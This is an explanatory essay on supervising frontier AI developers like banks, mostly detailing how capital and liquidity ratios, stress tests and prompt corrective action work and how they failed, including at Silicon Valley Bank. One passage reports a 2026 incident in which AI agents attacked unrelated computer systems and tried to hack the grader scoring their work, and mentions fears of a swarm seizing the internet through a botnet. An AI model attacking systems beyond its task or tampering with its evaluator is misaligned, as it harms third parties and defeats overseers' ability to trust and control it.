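# Measuring the danger of frontier AI: what could stand in for bank capital and liquidity ratios

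## Why bank supervision is proposed for AI and what is missing

In bank supervision, public officials continuously oversee banks and can inspect their private records and order them to change how they do business. Governments supervise banks because the failure of a large bank hurts people who never chose to deal with it, and outsiders can rarely tell from published accounts how close a bank is to failing. Researchers, investors and the head of at least one AI company now propose similar oversight for the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. Bank supervisors can use numbers that banks, officials and investors all recognise as measures of how much trouble a bank could survive, but nobody has yet produced a comparable number for the danger an AI system poses.

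### What a bank supervisor does

Three US federal agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) place teams of examiners inside the commercial banks they oversee. The examiners spend much of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks submit on their business lines and risk controls, looking for unusual changes. They also meet regularly with people at the bank, from the board down to individual specialists, and ask open questions, such as how a manager became comfortable with a particular decision. Occasionally a team picks one subject, such as the bank's commercial property lending, and reviews the underlying files in depth. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

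In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, Chris Hughes (2026) writes that bank examiners judge how well a bank's leaders manage risk, not just whether its paperwork is complete. They can force the bank to correct any shortcomings they find.

Supervision means oversight in which officials have continuing access to a firm's private information and discretion to act on it, beyond enforcing fixed rules. An official who enforces a rule can act only if a firm has broken it, whereas a supervisor can object to a bank that has broken no rule, for instance because nobody senior is checking its fastest-growing business. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills's summary of his longer article on the subject, describes responses ranging from informal guidance, through required changes and delayed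 product launches, to formal enforcement.

Wills lists several drawbacks of discretion: officials may decide arbitrarily, firms may not know how to comply, and supervisors may grow too deferential to the industry. Even in banking, people disagree about how much discretion examiners should have. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that US regulators recently raised the threshold for criticising a bank, and that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants them to scrap the change.

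Equity and liquidity are two of the things a bank examiner watches most closely. Equity is what would be left for a bank's owners if the bank sold everything it owns and paid everything it owes. Losses reduce equity first, so a bank with more equity can lose more before its depositors and other creditors lose money.

Liquidity is a bank's ability to make the payments due now, using cash or assets it can sell quickly at close to full price. A bank can have ample equity and still run out of liquidity, because depositors can withdraw their money in an afternoon, faster than the bank can turn thirty-year mortgages into cash.

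### The companies and the harms at issue

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that the United States has five to ten such firms and that producing a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They propose regulating each company as a whole instead of particular models, and note that American law already treats financial services and insurance this way because risky products in those fields change quickly. The small number of firms also makes bank-style supervision practical, since a government can afford a permanent team of officials for every company only when there are few companies.

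Most of the proposals concern a few severe harms. A model might help someone develop or use a biological weapon, or it might find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems at a scale human attackers could not manage. Its developer might also lose control of it. This last worry applies mainly to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction and could pursue goals that nobody gave them.

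The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026 (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models) made loss of control easier to picture. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

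### The comparison with banks in the current debate

Wills argues that supervision suits a field where officials face too much uncertainty to write good rigid rules and need time to build expertise. A more demanding version, dedicated continuous supervision, would give each frontier developer its own permanent team of officials, who would receive information all the time and not only around model releases.

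In his September 2026 essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The evaluators are to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Anthropic has already started with researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*.

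Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, thinks the precedent is good and would go further. He wants Congress to create a public agency, perhaps called the Office of AI Supervision, whose technically trained examiners would work alongside each frontier developer from the earliest stages of a model's design. The examiners would run stress tests, like those in which the largest banks have to show that they could survive a severe recession. AI companies would have to show, in scenarios they had not seen beforehand, that their staff could override or shut down a system that had gained control of a power grid, a payment network or a transport system. Hughes would also move lead examiners between companies every three years, because AI changes faster than banking. The limit at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is five years.

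Part of Hughes's argument is against the bipartisan Frontier Act, a bill before Congress that would make the largest AI companies hire federally accredited evaluators for continuing safety reviews. Hughes objects that letting a company pick and pay its own evaluator recreates the conflict of interest that discredited credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Hughes also objects that the bill sets up no independent supervisor and puts no resident examiners inside the companies.

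Greg Jensen, managing chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, argued in an interview with The Information on September 17, 2026 that the largest holders of AI computing power should face the same kind of regulation as systemically important banks, meaning banks so large that the failure of one would endanger the financial system (Bridgewater, *Greg Jensen*). He suggested a threshold of more than about 5% of American or global computing power, according to Yang's Chinese report on the interview, *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*. Jensen was also open to capping how much computing power any one company may hold, which he likened to the limits that some financial markets place on a trader's position. Bridgewater has since taken its ideas to policymakers in Washington. It also wants regulators to interview laboratory staff regularly about the risks of models still in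 development, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026).

Leaders of AI companies have proposed models other than bank supervision. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Mark Thomas (2026), who had proposed a FINRA for AI that April, reports that Google has adopted the structure too. Finance has therefore supplied at least two models, which differ in who supervises. A FINRA-style body would belong to the industry and answer to the government, whereas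 Hughes's examiners would be public officials.

### The missing number

Finance has widely accepted measures of risk. The capital ratio compares a bank's equity with its assets, weighted by risk, and the liquidity coverage ratio compares its easily sold assets with the cash it might lose in a month of stress. Traders use value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. People argue about all of these measures, and some have failed badly, but a banker and an examiner who disagree about a bank can usually refer to the same figure.

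Frontier AI has no such figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan see considerable uncertainty and disagreement about how to identify and measure the risks, when they will arise and how to respond to them. They think reducing that uncertainty is arguably the main task of regulation for now. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, sees the same problem with insurance. He finds mandatory cover for AI companies an interesting idea, but insurers would have to price risks that are hard to measure and have little historical data.

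The numbers that do appear in AI proposals mostly measure size. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (and, after an amendment, more than $100 million in computing costs). Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research finding showed that such models were especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and that most supporters of the bill defended the threshold as a rough proxy for the next generation of models. The proxy was already unreliable by the time of the veto. That same month, OpenAI released o1, whose results improved when it had more computing time to work on each question. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

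Jensen's 5% threshold is open to a similar complaint, though its purpose is more modest. A company's share of the world's computing power can be used to decide whether to supervise it, but not to tell whether it is careful or reckless. Bank regulators also use size to decide which banks to watch most closely, but they can then judge each bank by its capital and liquidity ratios.

Developers and researchers do have other evidence to offer, and most of it falls under one of three headings:

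- A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, especially of abilities that could cause serious harm.
- An incident rate is the number of harmful or near-harmful events divided by a measure of use, such as agent runs or hours.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident illustrates how far this evidence is from a ratio. Measured by financial losses, the incident would count as close to zero, while Amodei treats it as a warning of possible catastrophe. Both assessments can be correct, and there is no accepted method for deriving one from the other.

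### Measurement, agreement and obligation

People who say that AI lacks a capital ratio may mean that nobody can measure the danger, that the parties do not agree on a measure, or that nobody is required to act, whatever the measurements show. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

Measuring the danger of an AI system requires an observable quantity that rises when serious harm becomes more likely or more severe and falls when it becomes less so. A test of a model's abilities covers only part of this, because two companies with equally capable models could pose quite different dangers. Amodei (2026) observes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The chance of losing control of the system depends on how carefully the developer trained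 it.

People can agree on a bad measure. Before the financial crisis, investors relied on rating agencies' grades for mortgage-backed securities, which are bundles of home loans. Lorica notes that the banks selling these securities also paid for the ratings, and that plenty of shaky bundles received top grades. Conversely, a developer might devise a sound test of its own models and find that its rivals, its critics and the government all prefer different ones.

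A duty to act depends on law or contract. Bank regulators attach consequences to a capital ratio, so a bank that falls below the minimum cannot carry on as before. Without such consequences, even an accurate and undisputed warning may change nothing, and Hughes admits that bank examiners have sometimes identified a danger and taken no effective action. A duty to act can also exist without a measure of danger. Senate Bill 1047 would have imposed legal duties on developers above a threshold based only on the scale of training. Hughes's shutdown drill would require a company to prove that its staff could regain control in a given scenario, but a company could pass even if everyone involved still disagreed about how dangerous its models were.

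## How capital and liquidity ratios are calculated

Nobody can directly observe the probability that a bank will fail. Daniel Tarullo contrasts banks with factories in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency can measure a plant's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but no examiner could check whether a bank was keeping its risk of failure below 1%. Bank regulators therefore set limits on surrogate measures, which are observable quantities that stand in for this risk. The main ones are a bank's equity and its liquidity.

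Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, adds that every minimum reflects a choice about how much to give up for safety. A bank could avoid nearly all risk of default by buying only US Treasury bonds, but it would then lend nothing to households or businesses. Officials keep revising the minimums. In 2023 US regulators proposed rules that would have raised equity requirements for large banks by an estimated 16%, and a 2024 version would have raised them by 9% for the largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The March 2026 proposals would instead cut requirements by an estimated 7.1% for banks with less than $100 billion of assets. The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final version for December 10, 2026, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026). In early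 December, the agencies' 2013 rules, as amended, were still in force.

The ratios also existed long before they had legal force. Tarullo writes that until the 1980s, US agencies used minimum capital ratios only as guidelines. A low ratio drew a supervisor's attention, and the supervisor decided whether to act. The agencies adopted their first binding capital rule, a very simple one, in 1985.

### Capital and leverage

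The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, writes the international standards that national regulators turn into law. It counts as common equity a bank's ordinary shares, the profits it has kept and certain other reserves, less items such as goodwill that would be worth little in a crisis. The main capital ratio is:

capital ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

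To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects how likely the asset is to lose value, and adds up the results. Take a bank with $100 billion of assets and the weights that US rules currently give to government bonds, ordinary home loans and loans to companies:

| Asset | Amount ($bn) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
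| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Company loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

If the bank has $6 billion of equity, its capital ratio is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. (A real bank would also add risk-weighted amounts for trading losses and for operational failures such as fraud.)

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets three minimums, each a percentage of risk-weighted assets. Common equity must be at least 4.5%. Tier 1 capital, which adds certain perpetual securities that can absorb losses while the bank is still operating, must be at least 6%. Total capital, which also includes some long-term debt that ranks behind deposits, must be at least 8%. A bank also needs a 2.5% buffer of common equity to avoid restrictions, which raises the common equity it needs to at least 7%. Regulators can add further buffers during credit booms and for banks whose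 failure would endanger the financial system.

Risk weights can be wrong, so regulators also use a ratio that ignores them:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total assets

The example bank's only Tier 1 capital is its equity, so its leverage ratio is 6%. The US minimum is 4%, and larger banks must also keep Tier 1 capital above 3% of a broader total that includes commitments not shown on the balance sheet, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. If the bank sold all its loans and bought government bonds, its risk-weighted assets would fall to zero. The risk-weighted rule would then require no capital, but the leverage rule would still require $4 billion.

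Which of the two rules matters more varies from bank to bank. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*, leverage requirements increasingly force banks to hold more capital than the risk-weighted rules do, which some critics say defeats the purpose of matching capital to risk. Regulators have since eased the leverage rule for the largest banks, effective April 1, 2026 (Markets Media, *U.S. Agencies Issue Final Rule to Modify Regulatory Capital*).

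Now suppose the bank loses $3 billion on its company loans, which is only 3% of its assets but half its equity. The loss reduces equity to $3 billion, the loans to $37 billion and risk-weighted assets to $57 billion. The capital ratio falls from 10% to about 5.3%, which is above the 4.5% minimum but well inside the buffer. The leverage ratio falls to 3.1%.

### How loss histories become risk weights

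Banks can take their risk weights from a regulator's table, as in the example, or, with a supervisor's permission, calculate some of them from their own records. The second method starts from a loss history, a record of past losses large enough to estimate how often and how badly a type of asset fails. The basic formula is:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

Suppose the bank has followed 2,000 similar companies for ten years and 200 of them have defaulted. That is 200 defaults in 20,000 company-years, or a 1% probability of default each year. If the bank usually recovers 60% of what a defaulting company owes, its loss given default is 40%. On $40 billion of loans, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.4 × $40 billion, or $160 million a year.

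A bank treats losses of that size as a normal cost of lending and covers them with the interest it charges. It needs equity for the years when losses are much worse. The Basel formula therefore asks how many borrowers would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand:

capital per dollar lent = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD]

PD and LGD are the probability of default and the loss given default. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers tend to get into trouble together, and the rules set it at about 0.19 for these loans. The formula turns an ordinary default rate of 1% into a bad-year rate of about 14%. Subtracting the 1% that the bank already expects and multiplying by the 40% loss given default gives about 5.2 cents of capital per dollar lent. Adjusting for the loan's remaining term of two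 and a half years raises this to 6.6 cents. Multiplying by 12.5, the reciprocal of the 8% minimum for total capital, gives a risk weight of 82%.

With that weight in place of the standard 100%, the bank's capital ratio before the loss rises from 10% to 11.4%, although its loans and equity have not changed. If the bank estimated the probability of default at 0.5%, the weight would fall to 62% and the ratio would reach 13.4%, so a bank has a motive to choose optimistic estimates. Partly for this reason, the Basel Committee requires a bank to report risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of the amount calculated from the standard tables. For the example bank that floor is $43.5 billion, so no model could raise its ratio above 13.8%.

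The method works best when the records include plenty of defaults and at least one serious recession. The Basel rules require at least five years of default data, but five good years can easily make a loan book look safer than it is. The $3 billion loss in the example is nearly nineteen times the expected annual loss, and it exceeds the loss of about $2.2 billion that the formula implies for a once-in-a-thousand-years recession. A bank that lost that much should first suspect that its estimates were wrong, rather than that it was unlucky.

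US regulators have come to trust these calculations less. Their March 2026 proposal would remove banks' internal models for credit and operational risk from the capital rules, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). The weights would then come from tables, which are also based partly on past losses but not on each bank's own estimates.

### Liquidity

Several financial firms got into difficulty in 2007 because they had not kept track of their liquidity risk, and the Basel Committee responded with the liquidity coverage ratio, as BIS's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio (LCR)* (2018) recounts:

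liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

High-quality liquid assets include cash, central bank reserves and government bonds. The Basel Committee's *LCR20 Calculation* bases the outflows on a hypothetical month in which some depositors withdraw their money, lenders refuse to renew part of the bank's short-term borrowing, rating agencies downgrade the bank by three notches and customers draw on unused credit lines. In normal times the ratio must be at least 100%, so that the bank could get through the month on its own liquid assets.

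The example bank has $94 billion of debts and $6 billion of equity. Suppose it owes $60 billion to households with insured deposits, $24 billion to companies with uninsured deposits and $10 billion to investors in long-term bonds. The Basel standard assumes that 5% of stable household deposits and 40% of ordinary uninsured company deposits leave within a month, or $3 billion and $9.6 billion. None of the long-term bonds fall due that month. If borrowers are due to repay $1.2 billion, the bank can count half of it, or $0.6 billion, because it will probably want to keep lending to its customers. The net outflow is 3 + 9.6 − 0.6, or $12 billion. The bank holds $20 billion of government bonds, so its ratio is 20 / 12, or 167%.

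The liquidity ratio depends heavily on the assumption that companies withdraw 40% of their deposits. If they withdrew everything, the net outflow would be $26.4 billion and the ratio would be only 76%. Regulators choose these percentages in advance, and a real run may be much faster, as Silicon Valley Bank's was in 2023. The $3 billion loan loss would cut the capital ratio by almost half but leave the liquidity ratio at 167%, because the bank would still have the same bonds and deposits. In practice, news of the loss might cause the companies to withdraw their money.

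A companion measure, the net stable funding ratio, is the funding a bank can count on for the next year divided by the stable funding its assets require. It must be at least 100%. Equity and long-term bonds count in full, insured household deposits almost in full, and most short-term company deposits at half their value. Long-term loans require far more stable funding than government bonds do. The example bank has $85 billion of stable funding. If almost all its loans have more than a year to run, it needs about $69 billion, so its ratio is a little over 120%.

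### Stress tests

A capital ratio describes a bank as it is now, using weights set in advance. Stress tests estimate what the ratio would be in a severe recession. According to the Federal Reserve's *Background* (2026), it writes a scenario and feeds it, along with data from the banks, into its own models of losses and income. The models project each bank's capital quarter by quarter for just over two years.

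In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks stayed above their common equity minimums. Ally Financial's capital ratio fell from 10.2% to a projected 7.8%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Bank-Specific Results*. For all 32 banks together, the ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, with projected losses of $708 billion.

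That was the smallest fall since 2020. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes this to the interest rates assumed in the scenario, not to better loan quality, so it does not mean that banks had become safer. Results can be compared between banks that take the same test, but may not be comparable across years, even for the same bank.

The Federal Reserve normally uses the test results to set capital buffers for the largest US banks. Each bank's buffer depends on how far its ratio falls in the test and replaces the flat 2.5% buffer, with a minimum of 2.5%. The Fed has frozen current requirements until 2027 while it revises its models. In September 2026 its board voted 6-1 to average results over two years and to ask for public comment on the scenarios and models each year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks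 will therefore see the proposed scenarios well before the test, whereas Hughes wants AI companies to face scenarios they have not seen.

### Checking value-at-risk models

Supervisors can check a bank's forecast of its trading losses against the outcome every day. Suppose the bank's model estimates a one-day value at risk of $10 million with 99% confidence. If the model is right, the bank should lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exception.

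Supervisors backtest the model by counting the exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should produce two or three. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone. The US rules in force multiply the bank's value at risk by 3 in the green zone, by a number that rises with each exception in the yellow zone, and by 4 in the red zone, so a bank with an unreliable model must hold more capital. Supervisors can also withdraw permission to use the model.

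Even 250 observations leave plenty of room for error. If exceptions occur independently, a correct model has an 11% chance of landing outside the green zone in any given year, though it would reach the red zone only about once in 4,000 years. A model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The yellow zone gives supervisors a reason to investigate the exceptions before they decide that the model is at fault.

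The count also doesn't reflect the size of a loss, so a loss of $11 million and a loss of $1 billion each count as one exception. The Basel Committee's newer market-risk standard bases the capital requirement on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, and keeps the count of exceptions as a check. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the US proposal of March 2026 would make a standard calculation the default and allow a bank to use its own model only with a supervisor's approval, one trading desk at a time.

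### What a breach sets off

Bank regulators attach a trigger to each capital ratio, a level at which the bank or its supervisor must act. The first is at the top of the buffer, where common equity equals 7% of risk-weighted assets. A bank below that level can stay in business, but the Basel rules make it keep 40% of its profits instead of paying them out in dividends, share buybacks or discretionary bonuses. That share rises in steps to 100% as the ratio approaches 4.5%. At 5.3%, for example, it is 80%.

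That assumes the bank has enough other capital to meet the Tier 1 and total minimums. The example bank's only capital is equity, so all three of its weighted ratios are 5.3% after the loss, below the 6% Tier 1 minimum and the 8% total minimum. It has therefore used up its buffer and falls under a harsher regime.

In the United States that regime is prompt corrective action. Congress created it in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, and it requires regulators to act as a bank's capital deteriorates. The thresholds in eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), which were current in June 2026, are:

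| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | under 8% | under 6% | under 4.5% | under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | under 6% | under 4% | under 3% | under 3% |
| *Example bank after its loss* | *5.3%* | *5.3%* | *5.3%* | *3.1%* |

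A bank is critically undercapitalized, the lowest category, if its tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less.

A bank's capital category is the lowest one that any of its ratios puts it in. The example bank's common equity ratio is adequate, and its Tier 1 and leverage ratios alone would make it undercapitalized, but its total capital ratio is below 6%, so it is significantly undercapitalized.

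Under the rules in the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), any undercapitalized bank must stop paying dividends. It generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and its parent company must guarantee the plan. The bank can expand only within strict limits, and it needs permission to buy other companies, open branches or enter new lines of business. A significantly undercapitalized bank also faces a cap on senior executives' pay and at least one further measure, such as an order to sell new shares, shrink or dismiss its directors.

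To become adequately capitalized again, the example bank could raise about $1.6 billion of new equity. If no investor wanted the shares, it could sell $22 billion of its company loans, well over half of those it has left, and use the money to repay depositors. This assumes the loans sell at full price. The trigger protects depositors, but companies may find it hard to borrow if many banks reach it at once.

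Another $1.1 billion of losses would make the bank critically undercapitalized. The regulator would then have 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over a failed bank, or to document why another course would be better. It would have to make that case again every 90 days. If the bank were still in the lowest category after about a year, the regulator would have to appoint a receiver unless the bank met certain conditions. These include having a positive net worth, and both the regulator and the FDIC's chairman would have to certify that the bank was viable.

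Supervisors can still treat a bank as if it were one category lower when they find it in an unsafe condition, or when it has not corrected a poor examination rating. But they cannot put a bank in the lowest category this way, because that category depends only on the bank's capital ratio.

The liquidity coverage ratio has a looser trigger. The Basel Committee expects banks to use their liquid assets in a crisis, even if that takes them below 100%, because a reserve they were afraid to spend would not help them in a run. A bank must tell its supervisor immediately if its ratio has fallen below 100% or is about to. It must explain why, what it is doing about it and how long the shortfall may last. The supervisor then decides how to respond, based partly on whether the trouble is confined to one bank or has spread across the market.

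## How bank ratios have failed

A bank can report capital well above every minimum just weeks before it fails, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023. The ratios have also failed in less visible ways. Banks have rearranged their lending to suit the rules, regulators have given dangerous assets low risk weights, and banks that calculate their own weights have assigned very different ones to the same loans. People who want an AI equivalent of the capital ratio are therefore asking for something that banking has only partly achieved.

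### Credit lines of just under a year

A credit line is a bank's promise to lend up to an agreed amount whenever the customer asks. The first Basel rules gave a line of up to one year a risk weight of zero and a longer line a weight of 50%. Since the minimum for total capital was 8%, a bank needed $40 million of capital for a $1 billion line lasting 366 days and none for the same line lasting 364 days.

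Predictably, as Tarullo puts it, a high percentage of credit lines came to last just under a year. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and wrote about it. This is a simple example of gaming, or improving a measured number without reducing the risk behind it.

The rule also undermined the evidence for its own weights. Regulators had presumably chosen a weight of zero after looking at a mixture of lines, some lasting a month and some eleven months, and customers are more likely to draw on the longer ones. Once banks bunched their lines at the top of the range, the typical "short" line was riskier than those regulators had studied. Economists call this the Lucas critique. A pattern in past data may break down once a policy relies on it, because people respond to the policy.

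After the 2008 crisis, regulators imposed capital and liquidity charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer more "uncommitted" lines, with an informal assurance that they will honour them. Banks do not formally report these lines, so a regulator needs someone inside the bank to find them. Informal promises can be expensive. During the mortgage boom, banks set up separate companies to buy and repackage home loans. When some of these companies ran short of cash, the banks supported them without any contractual duty, apparently to protect their reputations.

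### Mortgage securities with two layers of protection

Mortgage securities could leave a bank with too little capital even if it hadn't gamed the rules. Before 2008, some of these securities had both a AAA rating and a guarantee from a specialist bond insurer, which promised to pay if the homeowners did not. Because of this, they received very low risk weights. At a weight of 20%, for example, a bank needs only 1.6 cents of capital per dollar of securities, so a 2% loss would exceed the required capital.

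The two protections both depended on the housing market, although they looked independent. When the market collapsed, homeowners defaulted on loans inside the supposedly safe securities. Some of the insurers had little other business and could not pay what they had promised.

Tarullo points out that badly made loans can perform satisfactorily until a shock arrives, so a bank can accumulate them for a long time before anyone outside notices. The leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, offers some protection. But it requires as much capital for a short-term Treasury bill as for an unsecured loan to a new business, so most regulators want it only as a backup.

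### Different weights for the same loans

One alternative to regulators' tables, which can be wrong, is to use banks' own models. The Basel Committee has tested these models by giving several banks the same assets to assess. In one exercise, 15 international banks calculated capital requirements for a hypothetical trading portfolio (Basel Committee, 2013). *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (Basel Committee, 2013) describes a larger exercise that compared how 32 major banks rated the same governments, banks and companies.

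The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed on how likely borrowers were to default and what share of the loan the bank would lose if they did. These differences could move an outlier's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10%. Two banks with identical loans and equity could therefore report 8% and 12%, a gap wider than the 2.5% buffer that is supposed to keep a bank out of trouble.

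Most banks fell within a narrower range. When the committee looked at the actual portfolios of more than 100 banks, it found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned. The models picked up these differences, but not precisely enough for a supervisor to read much into a gap of a point or two between banks.

The banks disagreed most about governments and least about companies. Governments seldom default, so banks have few past losses from which to estimate future ones, and the committee suggested that this partly explained the disagreement. A second study, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2016), extended the work to households and small businesses.

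The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) calls the variation in banks' modelled risk weights "unacceptably wide" and acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise those weights. The reforms barred banks from using their own models for shares. For loans to other banks and to large companies, a bank could still estimate the probability of default but had to use the regulators' figure for the loss given default. The reforms also set minimum values for some of the remaining estimates.

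The same reforms introduced the 72.5% minimum for modelled risk-weighted assets, known as the output floor. For example, a bank with a capital ratio of 8% under the standard tables and 13.3% under its own models can report no more than 11%.

The floor does not show which models are optimistic. A cautious bank with safe borrowers may hit the floor while a reckless one stays just above it. Any mistake in the tables, such as too low a weight for insured mortgage securities, also carries over into the floor.

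The committee planned to phase in the output floor over five years, starting at 50%. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes how the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have since taken different approaches to the reforms. The US proposal of March 2026 has no output floor for market risk, according to an analysis published by Mondaq. Even a ratio based on an international standard can mean different things in different countries.

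### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. When investors poured money into start-ups, the start-ups deposited it at SVB, whose assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds backed by the US government. Such bonds are almost certain to be repaid, but they lose market value when interest rates rise.

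The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* compares the bank's parent company with other large banking groups at the end of 2022:

| Measure | SVB | Large-bank average |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | 12% | 10% |
| Uninsured deposits as a share of all deposits | 94% | 41% |
| Securities as a share of total assets | 55% | 25% |
| Held-to-maturity securities as a share of all securities | 78% | 42% |

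SVB had a better capital ratio than its peers, but the other rows show why it was no safer. Almost all its depositors stood to lose money if it failed, and more than half of its assets were securities whose value depended heavily on interest rates.

The losses on those securities barely appeared in its official figures. If a bank intends to keep a bond until it matures, accounting rules let it record the bond at its original cost, whatever the market price. According to the Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, SVB's unrecognised losses on these held-to-maturity bonds rose from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, nearly as much as the bank's equity of $15.5 billion.

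SVB had lost another $2.5 billion on bonds that it was prepared to sell. The largest banks must count such losses in their capital, but smaller ones can opt out, and SVB had. The Federal Reserve later calculated that including them would have reduced the group's capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still far above the 7% below which restrictions begin. In March 2026, regulators proposed ending the opt-out, but that change would have covered only this smaller loss. Subtracting the held-to-maturity losses as well would have left SVB with almost no regulatory capital, even after allowing for tax.

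This does not quite prove that SVB was already doomed, because when interest rates rise, deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank. That offsets some of its losses on bonds, but only as long as the depositors stay.

SVB had also escaped the standard liquidity rules. A 2018 law raised the asset threshold at which the toughest requirements automatically apply from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve loosened its own rules the following year. Under the older rules, SVB would have had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio in full. Federal Reserve staff calculated from the bank's monthly reports that its ratio would have been 99.3% in March 2022, 73.2% that September and 82.6% in February 2023. SVB would have missed the 100% minimum in every month they checked.

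Under the newer rules, a bank of SVB's size had to meet a reduced version of the ratio, and only if it relied heavily on short-term funding from financial markets. SVB reached that threshold in December 2022 and would have had until late 2023 to comply. It would have passed the reduced test every month with at least 101%. Its net stable funding ratio, which covers a one-year period, would also have been above 100%. The same reports could produce a pass or a fail, depending on which version of the rule applied.

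SVB did have to run a liquidity test of its own design, and it failed that test in July 2022. Its supervisors took no action, and Tarullo thinks they may have accepted management's argument that the shortfall was "operational" rather than "real". When SVB's interest-rate model showed that the bank had breached a risk limit, the bank changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

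On March 8, 2023, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and asked for another $100 billion on March 10, the day regulators closed the bank. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

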